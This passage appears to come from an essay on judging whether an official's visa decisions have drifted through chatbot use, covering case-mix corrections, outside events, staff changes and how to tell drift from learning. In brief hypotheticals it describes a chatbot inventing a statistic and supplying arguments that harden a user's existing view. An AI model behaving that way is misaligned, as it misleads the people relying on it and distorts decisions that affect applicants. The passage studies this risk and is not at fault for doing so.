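The overall figure is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20% for the first year and 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40% for the second. The official appears to have become twice as harsh, although she treats each kind of case as she did before.

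The overseer can correct for this by comparing the two years separately for security cases and for all other cases. If she wants a single number, she can weight both years to the same mix of cases. With half of each kind, the official favours refusal 30% of the time in both years.

Sharma and colleagues made a similar check on a trend in their data. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. People were bringing more high-risk subjects to Claude, such as relationships, but the share also rose within those subjects, so the change of topics couldn't explain the whole increase. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to reveal their problems, or different people may have started rating their conversations.

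Sorting by topic can also miss changes within a topic. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined a four-week change in how a companion chatbot responded and tested whether users had simply started bringing it different things. The mix of broad categories stayed stable, but within one category the share of content close to signs of vulnerability rose from 3.0% to 4.3%. In the visa example, the "security" cases might mostly involve old minor convictions in the first year and suspected violence in the second. The overseer should therefore have someone grade each case for seriousness without seeing its date or the official's decision.

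### Events, parties and staff

Even a real change in how the official decides similar cases may have nothing to do with AI. After a terrorist attack, most people who decide visa appeals would probably become more cautious. The attack on a Manchester synagogue, for instance, came in the same week that West Midlands Police settled on their recommendation. Comparing the official with her colleagues accounts for such events fairly well if they affected everyone equally, but less well if she handles cases from the region the attacker came from.

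Political pressure is harder to separate from a chatbot's influence, especially for ministers. A minister whose party promises tougher borders before an election may become harsher because she wants to keep her job. The best comparison is with ministers of the same party who don't use chatbots, but there may be only two or three of them, and their departments and ambitions will differ from hers. Speeches and party documents can at least show whether her new position appeared there before it did in her chats.

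A change of staff can look like a change in the official's values to anyone who relies on the prompts. If a new assistant starts typing them in March, the prompts may suddenly become blunter and mention applicants' families less often, even if the official's values are the same as in February. The overseer should find out who used the account and check whether any change in the prompts coincides with someone joining or leaving the office.

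Users may also become more candid. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that people felt closer to a chatbot over successive sessions and volunteered more information. The study doesn't establish that one caused the other, but the pattern makes early chats a doubtful baseline. An official who writes politely about applicants in her first month and rudely in her twentieth may have held the same opinions all along. Her decisions from before she used AI are better evidence of the opinions she started with.

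Several of these causes can act alongside the chatbot. Her party may harden its policy, her new assistant may write prompts that assume the harder line, and the chatbot may then supply arguments that make her more confident in it. Without the chatbot, her views might have shifted half as much, or just as much but more slowly. Comparing her with colleagues in the same party who don't use AI could give a rough estimate of the chatbot's effect, if there are enough of them.

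### Telling drift from learning

Officials should sometimes change their minds. An official may refuse more visas because she has learned something, possibly from the chatbot. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) includes acquiring new perspectives among the gradual changes it calls drift. Its main concern is that people may not notice the changes or understand what is causing them.

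An official may start deciding differently because her beliefs about the facts have changed or because her view of what is acceptable has changed. Suppose she approved most student visa applications from a certain country when she thought 4% of the students overstayed, but refuses most of them now that new figures put the rate at 15%. To find out which has changed, the overseer can give her an invented case with a stated risk of 4%. If she approves it, she is applying her old standard to new facts. If she refuses it, her standard has become stricter.

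The new information may be wrong. If a chatbot made up the 15%, she has kept her values but now has a false belief, and the remedy is to correct the figure.

A stricter standard can still result from learning. The official may have read an inspector's report on people whom employers exploited after their visas ran out, and decided that she had been taking the risk too lightly. The overseer could show her how her decisions changed, give her the best arguments against the change, and ask whether she stands by it. Her answer would help, but experiments on choice blindness showed that people can argue fluently for choices they never made. A note from the time that mentions the report would be more convincing.

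Sharma and colleagues judge a change by whether it is true to the person's own values. That is a sensible test for someone deciding whether to leave a partner, but it is not enough for an official deciding visa applications. She may sincerely become harsher than the law allows. Or a chatbot may have talked her out of a sincere prejudice, which would bring her decisions closer to the law.

So the overseer also has to ask whether the official's new standard is lawful and whether she has told anyone she is using it. If she refuses an applicant under a stricter rule that nobody announced, the applicant has grounds to complain, whether the rule came from a chatbot, the official's party or her own experience.
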